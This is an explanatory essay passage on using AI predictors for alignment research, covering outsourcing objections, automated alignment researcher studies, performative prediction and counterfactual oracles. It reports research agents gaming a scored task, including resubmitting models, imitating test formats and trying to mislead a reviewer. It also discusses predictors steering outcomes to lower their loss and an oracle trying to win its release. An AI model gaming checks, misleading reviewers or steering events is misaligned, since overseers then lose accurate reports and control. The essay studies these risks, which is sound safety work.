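Even if humans wrote the predicted page, they may have been wrong. Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, argues that people who don't understand alignment can't safely hand alignment research to an AI. He compares them to a client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. Such a client doesn't know what to ask for and can't tell an honest expert from one who hides the problems.

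Getting expert answers from a predictor means choosing which expert to predict, and Wentworth doubts that a non-expert client can choose well. In his example, someone asks a language model whether they will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it is only working out what text would usually follow the question. Their boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive them and trusts the answer, although the answer has nothing to do with what the action would cause. Wentworth expects real failures to be subtler. He worries most that the client won't notice them, because people can't use trial and error to fix a problem they don't know about.

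A later reviewer of the post replies that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it. The reviewer argues that if this were mostly false, even someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone. People also pay lawyers and engineers for work they couldn't do themselves. But the reviewer thinks outsourcing could work only for very cautious people who move one step at a time, and expects a reckless company to use an AI's advice recklessly. Wentworth himself thinks even partial expertise helps, so he mainly advises anyone who hopes to outsource alignment to learn more about it first.

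Conditioning on expert approval is a weaker remedy than it seems. Suppose 1% of papers that claim to solve alignment are right, and a panel of experts endorses 90% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. An endorsed paper then has about a 15% chance of being right. A second panel would help only if it made different mistakes from the first.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine this kind of shared error in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which considers a plan to use AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, for alignment research. They assume that the agents are not plotting against anyone. They worry about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an honesty test on a weak model implies about a stronger one. Mistakes on these tasks can survive review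 and add up to a confident report that a dangerous system is safe. Experiments eventually corrected physicists' belief that light travels through an invisible medium, but an alignment researcher may discover a mistake only after the AI is released, when it may be too late.

Combining results, like taking many samples, is hard because the errors may be correlated. If ten papers each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly indicating that an AI is safe, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on the same assumption, and it has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is 20%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to have more of these shared weaknesses than human research, because copies of one model have the same training.

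Only part of their argument applies to a pure predictor. They expect training on human approval to leave mainly the mistakes that reviewers miss, but a pure predictor isn't trained that way. They also worry about arguments that no human can follow, which are less likely to come up below the max-human level. But a user who conditions on expert endorsements is still selecting for approval, and the samples all come from one model, so they share its gaps in knowledge.

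### Careless users and rivals

A careful group can do everything right and still lose control of how people use such a model, which Hubinger and colleagues consider one of the largest difficulties with the proposal. Training a strong predictor is expensive, so they expect other developers to copy the leader's methods, but trying a new prompt costs almost nothing. Other teams would soon have equally good models and might prompt them without considering who the predicted author is. Even a member of the careful team might ask about their great-grandchildren out of curiosity, or look up stock prices for the year they plan to retire, and end up reading what a malign AI would write.

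Some users would also want dangerous text. Hubinger and colleagues imagine terrorists asking the model for text from a world where a pandemic prevented the development of advanced AI, then building the virus the text describes. Developers would need to secure their models and filter prompts, but these measures wouldn't help against a rival with its own model.

Rivals also add to the timeout risk. A predictor that can write alignment research can also write research on making AI more powerful, so Hubinger and colleagues expect little time between strong predictors and much more dangerous systems. They suggest starting early, with weaker models. Malign AIs are further off when those models are available, so predictions over a given number of years are safer, and users gain experience in conditioning. A predictor might also help its owners find arguments that persuade rivals to slow down, although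 Hubinger and colleagues warn that it could argue just as well for something false.

### Automated alignment researchers

In 2026, developers used AI for alignment research mainly by giving the work to systems trained as assistants and agents, rather than by having models predict what human researchers would write. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes having Claude look for ways to train a strong AI with a weaker one as its teacher. Anthropic concluded that automating research is already practical when a program can score the outcome.

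Anthropic supported a larger study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviours included deception, hallucination and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly chose a training method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The agents could see one another's results and build on them.

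The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed, so raising a model from 40% to 70% on a test closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests for each behaviour so that a method scored zero if it failed to improve the result on any of the tests. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test data or copying a stronger model's answers.

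In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. For all ten behaviours, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 people who had an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the methods of six human researchers closed 20% on average. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal for deception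 at only 20%. Chen and colleagues say the comparison with humans isn't direct. The humans couldn't see a score and try again, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The agent could only create training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is the closest the study comes to the plan of using one generation of AI to align the next. The scores covered only the ten behaviours, so they don't show that the two versions were about equally safe overall.

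Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the records of all 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents imitated the format of a test in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden method. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result. However, the reviewer was the same model as the agents, which is the kind of shared weakness that Bowkis and colleagues describe, and it could only count the cheating it recognized.

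The study doesn't answer Wentworth's objection, because Chen and colleagues chose problems with tests that can show whether a method works. A proposed solution to alignment as a whole has no such test. They exclude harder problems, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, and say that their results may not extend to open-ended research. They first titled the report *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but later dropped "Reliably" and limited the title's claim to well-characterized failures. After its earlier study, Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research was moving from ideas and experiments to designing good evaluations. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually design evaluations too, and a hidden flaw in one would then spread to all the research that optimizes for it.

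## Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast of alignment research in 2050 can change that research, because people will read it long before 2050. Laboratories might adopt the methods it describes, which would help produce the predicted research, or they might find a mistake and work on something else, which would prevent it. This can happen even if no malign AI is involved.

### Fixed points

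Let p be the probability that a predictor announces for an event, and let the response function r(p) be the true chance of the event once people have heard the announcement and reacted. If nobody reacts, r(p) is the same for every p, and the best forecast is that value. If people do react, the forecast is correct only when r(p) = p. Such a forecast is called a fixed point.

If r has no sudden jumps, at least one fixed point exists. At p = 0 the true chance can't be lower than the forecast, and at p = 1 it can't be higher, so the two must be equal at some p from 0 to 1. Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published the first proofs of this kind in 1954, out of concern about public forecasts of elections and markets.

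If r does jump, there may be no fixed point. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a Covid-19 forecast. Suppose officials order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above one half, and distancing always prevents an outbreak that would otherwise be certain. A forecast above one half then makes the outbreak impossible, and any other forecast makes it certain, so every forecast is wrong.

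There can also be too many fixed points. If a language model correctly represents that it is predicting its own output, r(p) = p for every p, so every prediction is a fixed point.

### A bank run

Suppose a trusted predictor announces the chance that a certain bank will suffer a run this week. If the announced chance is under 30%, most depositors stay calm, and the true chance of a run is 5%. If it is 30% or more, depositors hurry to withdraw their money, and the true chance is 99%. An announcement of 20% is therefore too high, and one of 50% is too low. The only accurate announcements are the fixed points, 5% and 99%.

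Both of these forecasts are accurate, but they don't get the same score. The expected log loss is:

- for 5%: −(0.05 ln 0.05 + 0.95 ln 0.95) ≈ 0.20
- for 99%: −(0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01) ≈ 0.06

A predictor that counted its own influence and minimized its loss would announce the run, and the announcement would cause it.

The 99% forecast scores better because it makes the outcome more certain. The expected log loss of an accurate forecast depends only on how uncertain the event is, not on whether it is good or bad. If calm depositors had only a 0.5% chance of causing a run, the expected loss for the calm forecast would be 0.03, and the same predictor would predict that the bank was safe. But the good outcome may not be the more predictable one. A bank that has collapsed is easier to forecast than one that is trying out a new business, and a population in which everyone reads the same articles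 is easier to forecast than one with varied tastes.

This kind of steering doesn't require long-term planning. The predictor in this example is still a pure predictor as Hubinger and colleagues define it, since it only minimizes the loss on its current forecast. To rule out the bank run, we must also assume that the predictor is consequence-blind, meaning that it ignores how its own prediction affects the outcome.

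### Good scores for inaccurate forecasts

The predictor in the bank example is at least truthful about the run it causes. But a predictor that counts its own influence may also get its best score from a false forecast. Suppose that each percentage point in the announcement moves the true chance of an event by 0.8 points:

r(p) = 0.5 + 0.8(p − 0.5)

Suppose also that the penalty is squared error, as in the Brier score. The expected penalty is (p − r)² + r(1 − r). The first term measures how wrong the announcement is, and the second measures how uncertain the event is.

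| Announced chance | True chance | Penalty for inaccuracy | Penalty for uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 66% | 0.002 | 0.224 | 0.226 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.006 | 0.148 | 0.154 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The only fixed point is 50%, and it has the highest total penalty. The predictor scores best by announcing either 0% or 100%, even though the event will fail to happen one time in ten after a 100% forecast.

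In this symmetrical case, exaggeration improves the score only if each point of change in the announcement moves the true chance by more than half a point. In asymmetrical cases, weaker influence is enough to distort the forecast. If the fixed point is 40% and each point moves the true chance by 0.3 points, the best-scoring announcement is 32.5%, and the event then happens 37.75% of the time.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who can't affect the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Log loss and squared error are both strictly proper. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) proves that such rules can reward inaccurate forecasts when the forecast affects the outcome. A response function describes how the outcome probabilities depend on the forecast, and a fixed point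 is a forecast that matches the probabilities it brings about. For every strictly proper rule, some response function has a single fixed point but gives a better score to a different forecast. This can happen even if people's reactions dampen the forecast instead of amplifying it. For response functions drawn at random from a broad, smooth class, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

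They also measured the error in a toy setting with five possible outcomes, using 948 random response functions and a version of the squared-error rule. On average, the distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities was 0.10, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. Real reactions to forecasts are unlikely to resemble random functions, so this result shows only that the errors needn't be tiny.

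For questions with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that keep the report with the best expected score as close to the truth as one likes, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. These rules are hard to use because they penalize errors very unevenly. If the true probability can move by up to one percentage point for each point the forecast moves, and the report has to stay within one percentage point of the truth, their rule penalizes a small error near two thirds about 4,000 times as heavily as the same error near one half. They proved that any rule with such a guarantee has this kind of imbalance. A model trained with such a rule might learn very little about events whose probability is near one half. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee an error below a certain size, and that minimum grows with the forecast's influence.

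In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. Chan constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this for yes-or-no questions.

A forecaster could instead announce what will happen under each possible reaction. In the Covid-19 example, the statement "no outbreak with distancing, an outbreak without it" is true whatever officials decide. But Boeken and colleagues proved that the usual scoring rules don't generally elicit correct forecasts of this kind. We observe only what happens under the policy officials choose, so the forecaster may score better by pushing them towards the policy whose results are easier to predict. This matters for anyone who asks a predictor to compare two plans and then carries out the one with the better forecast.

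### Retraining

Developers usually train a model, release it, collect new data and train it again. They rarely choose a prediction by working out all of its effects. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) set out a general theory of this process. They call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that follow its release gives the same model back. They call it performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data that its own release produces.

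One example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The coin lands heads 70% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points. If a model forecasts 70%, the coin lands heads 74% of the time. Retraining the model raises its forecast to 74%, which raises the frequency to 74.8%. With further retraining, the forecasts settle at 75%, the fixed point, where they are accurate. Minimizing the loss directly instead gives the performatively optimal forecast of 83%, which is exaggerated because the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time.

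Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles down like this if the loss function has a suitable shape and people's reactions change gradually enough as the model changes. The stable model is then also close to the optimal one. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one example, which follows the Covid-19 pattern, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts more than one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining makes the model alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

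Retraining can also converge on a bad outcome. In a bank-run example by Oesterheld and colleagues, the response function is smooth and has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Ten rounds of retraining lower a first forecast of 50% to 12% but raise a first forecast of 70% to 88%. The first forecast therefore decides whether the bank survives, even though no step favours a run, since each new forecast is based only on what followed the last one. Oesterheld and colleagues think a predictor trained this way could be safer than one that minimizes its loss directly, because its forecasts are honest and it doesn't select a fixed point to suit any goal. However, a user could still end up at the fixed point nobody wants.

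Later work studies how to make retraining settle when reactions are abrupt. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, note that a single stable model may not exist, and that finding one that does exist can be computationally intractable. They prove that developers can always reach stability by picking at random among several models produced during training, provided the training method does about as well over time as the best fixed model would have in hindsight. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) presents a method that needs exponentially fewer releases, which is useful because each release is an experiment on the public.

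This kind of stability is a weak guarantee of truth. In the example that alternates between 0 and 1, developers could split their releases evenly between a model that predicts exactly one half and a model that predicts slightly more. Over many rounds the outcome would be 1 half the time, so no other single prediction would do noticeably better on these data. But each announcement would make the outcome certain, so each prediction would be off by about one half, the largest error possible for a forecast of one half.

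The 2023 survey *Performative Prediction*, which shares its main title with the 2020 paper, compares stable points to echo chambers. The data that developers collect at a stable point never contradict the model, although a different model might have led to data on which its loss was much smaller. The data also don't show what would have happened if the published prediction had been different.

### Medical forecasts

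Medicine provides clear examples of harmful forecasts that look correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital trains a model to predict six-month survival from past records, in which every patient received radiotherapy, and then treats only the patients with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects but benefit most from radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients it helps most.

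Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and a 60% chance of living six months, with or without treatment. The other half have fast-growing tumours and a 40% chance of living six months with treatment, or 20% without.

| | Before the model is used | After |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours: treated? | Yes | Yes |
| Slow-growing tumours: alive after six months | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing tumours: treated? | Yes | No |
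| Fast-growing tumours: alive after six months | 40% | 20% |
| Model's AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUROC here measures how well the model ranks survivors above patients who died, with ties counting as half. It rises because the survival rates of the two groups now differ more. A hospital that judged the model by this measure would conclude that it was working better, even though the survival rate in one group had halved.

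Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that such cases arise under fairly ordinary conditions, and their simulations produced them without extreme treatment effects. They assumed the hospital had previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses a single yes-or-no feature. They used no patient data, so the paper shows this kind of harm is possible but not how often it occurs.

Checking calibration (comparing predicted frequencies with actual ones) would reveal the change in this example, because the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival and only 20% of them now survive. But medical researchers check calibration much less often than ranking. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved, under certain assumptions, that if a model stays calibrated after a hospital starts using it, its use has changed no outcomes, so it has been useless for deciding on treatment.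 A forecast that leads to better treatment should therefore become inaccurate. Retraining the model would also remove the warning sign, because the new model would accurately give these patients a 20% chance. The hospital would then go on withholding the treatment.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. If a model excludes everyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, patients who have had a stem-cell transplant may never receive ECMO. Their survival rate may then fall, and doctors won't learn that the machines have improved enough to help these patients.

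A forecast can also prevent learning without changing any outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes cases where the forecast changes only how the predicted outcome comes about, as when a patient who would have died anyway dies because doctors expected it and stopped treatment. The forecast was right, but the patient's record looks the same as that of someone whom treatment would have saved. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* warns that an AI trained on the results of such decisions could make the problem worse, and suggests giving those results less weight in training.

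### The Predict-O-Matic dispute

Hospitals and banks act on a forecast according to known rules, but people disagree about what a general predictor would do if it could learn about its own effects. Abram Demski's 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about a machine that learns to answer questions by reducing its prediction error. An engineer in the story argues that the machine's answer isn't separate from the event it expects, so the probability of the event given the answer is one. If so, forecasts that would each come true if announced are equally accurate. Late in the story, the machine sacrifices some short-term accuracy to shape people's personalities. One reader thought this part contradicted the rest, since a system trained only to reduce its error would have no reason to make that sacrifice.

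John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that such a machine would not make self-fulfilling predictions by default, and offered a prize for a good counterexample. He reasoned that the machine can't take the effects of its answer into account while it is still computing that answer. Its world model may include a device called the Predict-O-Matic, but nothing in the model identifies that device as the machine itself. People similarly have to study their own brains as they would any other object. Maxwell also compared the machine to a file-compression program, which has no special ability to compress its own source code.

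Evan Hubinger disagreed in the comments. He argued that if the training data contain information about the model, the model needs to represent how it makes predictions both in the machinery that makes them and in its knowledge of the world. Training favours simple models, and a simpler model would use one representation for both, which would amount to knowing that the device it has learned about is itself. Maxwell replied that training data are usually not about the model being trained. That reply is weaker now than it was in 2019, because recent training text contains a great deal about language models.

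Another commenter thought the answer depended on the training data. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, works the same way whether or not the model has a concept of itself. If developers score the model on data that its predictions affect, training will favour models that find fixed points. If they score it only on data it can't affect and then stop training, it probably won't behave this way. Maxwell didn't really dispute this argument, which shifts the disagreement from the model's self-knowledge to how developers train it.

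Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, describes ways a predictor could reach a fixed point without knowing anything about itself. It might only have noticed that a certain device's forecasts always come true. Suppose it is predicting what will happen to the bank in the earlier example, and in its first draft the device announces a 40% chance of a run. Depositors would then almost certainly start one, making the forecast wrong, so the predictor changes the announcement to 99%. The draft is now consistent, and the predictor stops revising. If the first draft had said 20%, the same process would have ended at 5%. Maxwell later conceded that this isn't certain to happen, because an intermediate revision can make the draft less plausible, but a fixed point would still be among the most plausible drafts.

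Maxwell also considered a predictor that simulates itself, with a smaller simulation inside that one, until the innermost copy runs out of computing power and fails. Each outer copy works out how people would react to the answer of the copy inside it, which applies the response function once more and may bring the answer closer to a fixed point. Similarly, if people keep asking the same question, and the predictor learns each time how they reacted to its last answer, its answers may stop changing only when they reach a fixed point. Two predictors that know about each other, but not about themselves, could do this together.

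Demski gave a more everyday example in the comments. A person often asks the predictor what they are going to do, and tends to do what it predicts if they can see how. Their behaviour becomes a little more regular, the predictor learns the new pattern, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. This happens even though nobody is trying to make the person predictable. A predictor that anticipated the process might predict its end point straight away.

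A predictor can make self-fulfilling forecasts without a model of itself. To deliberately choose the forecast with the lowest loss, however, it has to compare the results of announcing different forecasts, and something in its training has to reward it for making that comparison.

### What training on past text rewards

A predictor can arrive at the 99% forecast of a bank run through steering, drift or accident. It steers if it makes the forecast because depositors' reaction to it will lower the predictor's loss. It drifts if developers keep retraining it on the results of its own forecasts until it reaches 99%. It causes the run by accident if it overestimates the danger and depositors then make the forecast come true by withdrawing their money.

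Training on text that already exists does not reward steering, because the text stays the same whatever the model predicts. Ordinary gradient descent wouldn't directly reward steering even on live data, because each update treats the outcome as given. Suppose a model forecasts a 20% chance of a bank run, and runs follow 5% of the time when it does so. The updates would move its forecast towards 5% and keep it there, although forecasting 99% would have a lower loss, because no update compares the two forecasts. Reinforcement learning tries out different answers and reinforces those that earn the most reward, so it would make this comparison if developers rewarded a model for its score on events it could influence. Developers can avoid this by scoring the model only on questions whose answers were settled before it made its forecasts.

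One round of training on a fixed collection of text can't cause drift, which needs several rounds. But developers train each new model on more recent text, which records what people wrote and did after reading earlier models' output. The series of training runs therefore resembles the retraining in the bank example, even though no single run rewards a self-fulfilling forecast.

Training on past text does not protect against accidents. The model has never faced a question whose outcome depended on its answer, so its training doesn't determine how it will treat one. It may answer as if its forecast had no effect, or it may look for a forecast that would still be correct after people had heard it, as in Maxwell's examples.

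*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests when a learner exploits its influence over its own data. In one test, a very simple predictor forecast two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best forecast for both was zero. But if it forecast more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would be exactly zero at the next step and therefore easy to predict. The predictor could reduce its later error by accepting a larger error now. Predictors trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never did this.

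Krueger and colleagues got a different result when they kept the same loss function but added population-based training, in which many copies of a model learn in parallel. At regular intervals, the best fifth of the copies overwrite the worst fifth, and all the copies get slightly different learning settings. A copy that happened to make its own data easier got a lower loss and was more likely to survive, so large populations often learned to do this.

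Selection of this kind was not always necessary. In another test, a learner played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating reduced its score by half a point immediately and raised it by a full point on the next turn. Krueger and colleagues set the algorithm to count only the immediate reward, so it should never have cooperated. But in three of five runs with Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. It rarely changed its behaviour from one turn to the next, so cooperation usually came with the benefit of having cooperated before, and the algorithm attributed that benefit to the current move.

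Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that predicted which type of article each user would click. They designed the simulation so that the articles shown to users changed both their interests and how often they came back. After a few hundred steps, nearly all the remaining users were of a single type. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also made the mix of users and their interests change faster. It had this second effect only once accuracy was above about 60%, which suggests that a learner must be fairly good at prediction before it can exploit its influence. Moving the learners between different copies of the environment largely solved the problem in the two simple tests, but not in the simulated recommender.

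Krueger and colleagues used tiny models in environments designed to contain the incentive, so their results don't show how often large predictors will steer events. They do show that a sensible loss function isn't enough to prevent steering. A company that trained several language models on past text and kept the one that made the best forecasts over the following year would add an outer round of selection. If the forecasts were public, that selection could favour a model that had influenced events over one that had only described them.

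The risk that a prediction changes its own outcome depends on whether the user asks about the real future. If the user conditions the predictor on a ban on AI research in the year 2000, reading the answer can't change that hypothetical world, although people inside it may be reading predictions too. But if the user asks which alignment method will be in use at laboratories in 2030, the laboratories may adopt the method the predictor names.

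Suppose laboratories are choosing among ten methods, and whichever one a trusted predictor names as the favourite has an 80% chance of being adopted, with the other 20% split evenly among the rest. There are then ten accurate forecasts, one for each method, each with an expected log loss of 0.94, so accuracy gives the predictor no reason to name the safest method. If one method is flawed but easy to sell, and naming it gives it a 95% chance of adoption, the expected loss for that forecast is 0.31. A predictor that took its own influence into account would then name the flawed method.

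## Building a predictor that ignores its own influence

If laboratories adopt whatever alignment method a predictor names, a predictor that accounts for its own influence can score better by naming a flawed method than by naming a sound one. One way to remove this incentive is to score forecasts only when nobody reads them. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a question-answering AI that works this way, called a counterfactual oracle.

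### Hiding the answer at random

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst about the oracle. It is superintelligent, it tries to maximize its reward, and at least one of its possible answers would get people to release it from their control. Their procedure has four steps:

1. People ask about something they can measure later, such as a company's profit, and the oracle writes an answer.
2. A random event called an erasure happens with a small probability.
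3. If there is no erasure, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero and shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome, then scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.

Let F be the quantity in question, o the oracle's answer and S the scoring rule. Let I be 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward is then:

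R = I × S(F, o)

The reward is zero whenever people read the answer, so the oracle's reward depends only on cases where the answer is erased before anyone reads it. Its best answer is the expected value of F given an erasure, which is a forecast for a world where nobody read the answer. An answer that persuaded people to release the oracle would get no reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) illustrates this with a diagram containing two copies of the world. The reward depends only on the copy where nobody reads the answer, so the oracle cannot increase its reward by influencing the real one.

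Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned between 0 and 25 if nobody saw the forecast. If people saw it, investors and customers reacted, and the company earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast. The oracle was a small neural network that learned only from episodes in which its forecast was erased. Its error in those episodes fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. For example, it forecast 6 for a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw the forecast, and the company then earned 7.8. The only forecast that would have come true is 10.5, since 70% of 6 is 4.2 and 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

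This mismatch is useful when the forecast is a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will turn out false. In the earlier Covid-19 example, where no public forecast could be accurate, a counterfactual oracle would forecast an outbreak, and officials would then order distancing and prevent it.

Training an oracle only on erased answers is slow. If 1% of answers are erased, the oracle needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored examples, and each answer can be scored only once the outcome is known. Rubi and Johannes add in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that the operators will want the answers they lost. If they rephrase a question and read the new answer, the erased answer is scored in a world the oracle has influenced. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid putting an erased question to a second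 oracle. They also restrict which questions can be asked. For example, an oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if doctors test the treatment even when the oracle's answer is erased.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning, so people can read every real answer. The oracle's designers would have to be able to specify that world.

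The erasure also has to be independent of everything the question is about. If operators hid answers only on public holidays, the oracle would learn to forecast profits for holidays. It would be more worrying if the oracle treated tampering with the draw as likely, because its answer would then describe a world with a tamperer in it. Training on real erasures with real outcomes would tend to correct a mistaken belief about tampering, but a text predictor given only a description of a draw gets no such correction.

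### Asking a text predictor about an ignored answer

A user could try to get the same effect from a text predictor by conditioning it on a world where nobody looks at its predictions. But people rarely ignore a powerful predictor they have built. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the model may therefore infer an unusual explanation for the lack of readers, such as a deceptive AI that has already taken over.

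Hubinger and colleagues prefer a version closer to the counterfactual oracle. People commit in advance to ignore the predictor's output if a true random number generator, such as a quantum device, produces a certain number. The user then conditions the predictor on that number having come up. There is no longer any need for a strange explanation of why people ignore the output, provided the predictor has evidence that the real users made the same commitment or were at least willing to.

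The draw itself can still look suspicious. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.001 to a hidden AI that would always rig the draw so that people ignore the output. The chance that the draw was rigged then depends on how rare the "ignore" result is:

| Chance of an honest "ignore" result | Share of real answers people must give up | Probability that an AI rigged the draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 0.2% |
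| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 99.9% |

If people commit to discarding a prediction whenever a fair coin lands heads, conditioning on heads raises almost no suspicion of tampering, but they have to discard half their predictions. If they discard predictions only after a rare draw, they lose very few, but conditioning on that draw is dangerous because an AI hacking the generator becomes a more plausible explanation for it. Adding that the generator was truly random doesn't solve this, because the prompt can only contain an observation that it seemed random, and an AI able to hack the generator could fake that observation too.

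Rare draws could also lead people in the predicted world to suspect, like the predicted Bill Gates, that they are being simulated. For these reasons, Hubinger and colleagues are generally pessimistic about conditioning on people ignoring the output.

### Consequence-blindness

All these arrangements try to put the model in a situation where its prediction has no influence. A consequence-blind oracle would make them unnecessary. Rubi and Johannes, who coined the term, require such an oracle to ignore every relation between its prediction and the world it is predicting. The oracle then treats the rest of the world as constant, so only one prediction is valid and there are no multiple fixed points to choose among.

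Asking an oracle to predict a counterfactual world doesn't guarantee that it will ignore its own influence. Rubi and Johannes compare the oracle to a person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. The person knows the fight is fictional but may still pick the answer that will impress their friends. An oracle could likewise describe a world where nobody reads its answer, but shape the description to affect the real people who read it.

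An oracle might ignore its own influence because of its objective or because of what it doesn't know. In the first case, it knows that it exists and that people read its answers, but it predicts only what would happen if they didn't. Erasure training aims for this. In the second case, it doesn't know that anyone will see its predictions. Rubi and Johannes think the second kind of oracle would be safer but much harder to achieve, since a capable model might infer its own existence from something as simple as the fact that machines can make predictions.

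Training on past data doesn't determine whether a model ends up consequence-blind, since none of that data depended on the model's answers. Rubi and Johannes call this underspecification, meaning that the training data leave open which of several behaviours the model will show in a new situation. A model could learn from past text either to ignore its own influence or to account for it, since people often write about how a forecast will affect what it forecasts.

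Training leaves open some differences that matter, even among models that care only about accuracy. In the earlier bank example, a model that maximizes its expected score would announce the run, but a model that simply reports its probabilities has no reason to favour either accurate forecast. Rubi and Johannes think training is more likely to produce the second kind of model, because choosing the best-scoring report takes extra calculation that never improves the score on past data. This simplicity argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a model with real influence.

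A model could also try to make a forecast come true after giving it, for example through its answers to later questions. A model trained on past data has no opportunity to do this, so the training doesn't penalize it. Some readers of the post objected that oracles would by default optimize only for the current answer. Rubi replied that this was more likely than not, but that no gradient pushes towards it and no current test could confirm it.

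### Influence through other models

Even a predictor that ignores the influence of its own answer has to forecast a world that may contain other predictors. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle makes its forecast as if nobody will read it, but accounts for people reading its rival's.

Suppose two oracles forecast the profit of the company that earns 6 without a forecast. One published forecast affects the profit as before, and a second has no further effect. If the first oracle expects its rival to publish 6, it forecasts 7.8. The rival, expecting 7.8, forecasts 8.88, and the first oracle then forecasts 9.53. The forecasts are consistent with each other only when both are 10.5, the same fixed point that hiding the answer was meant to avoid.

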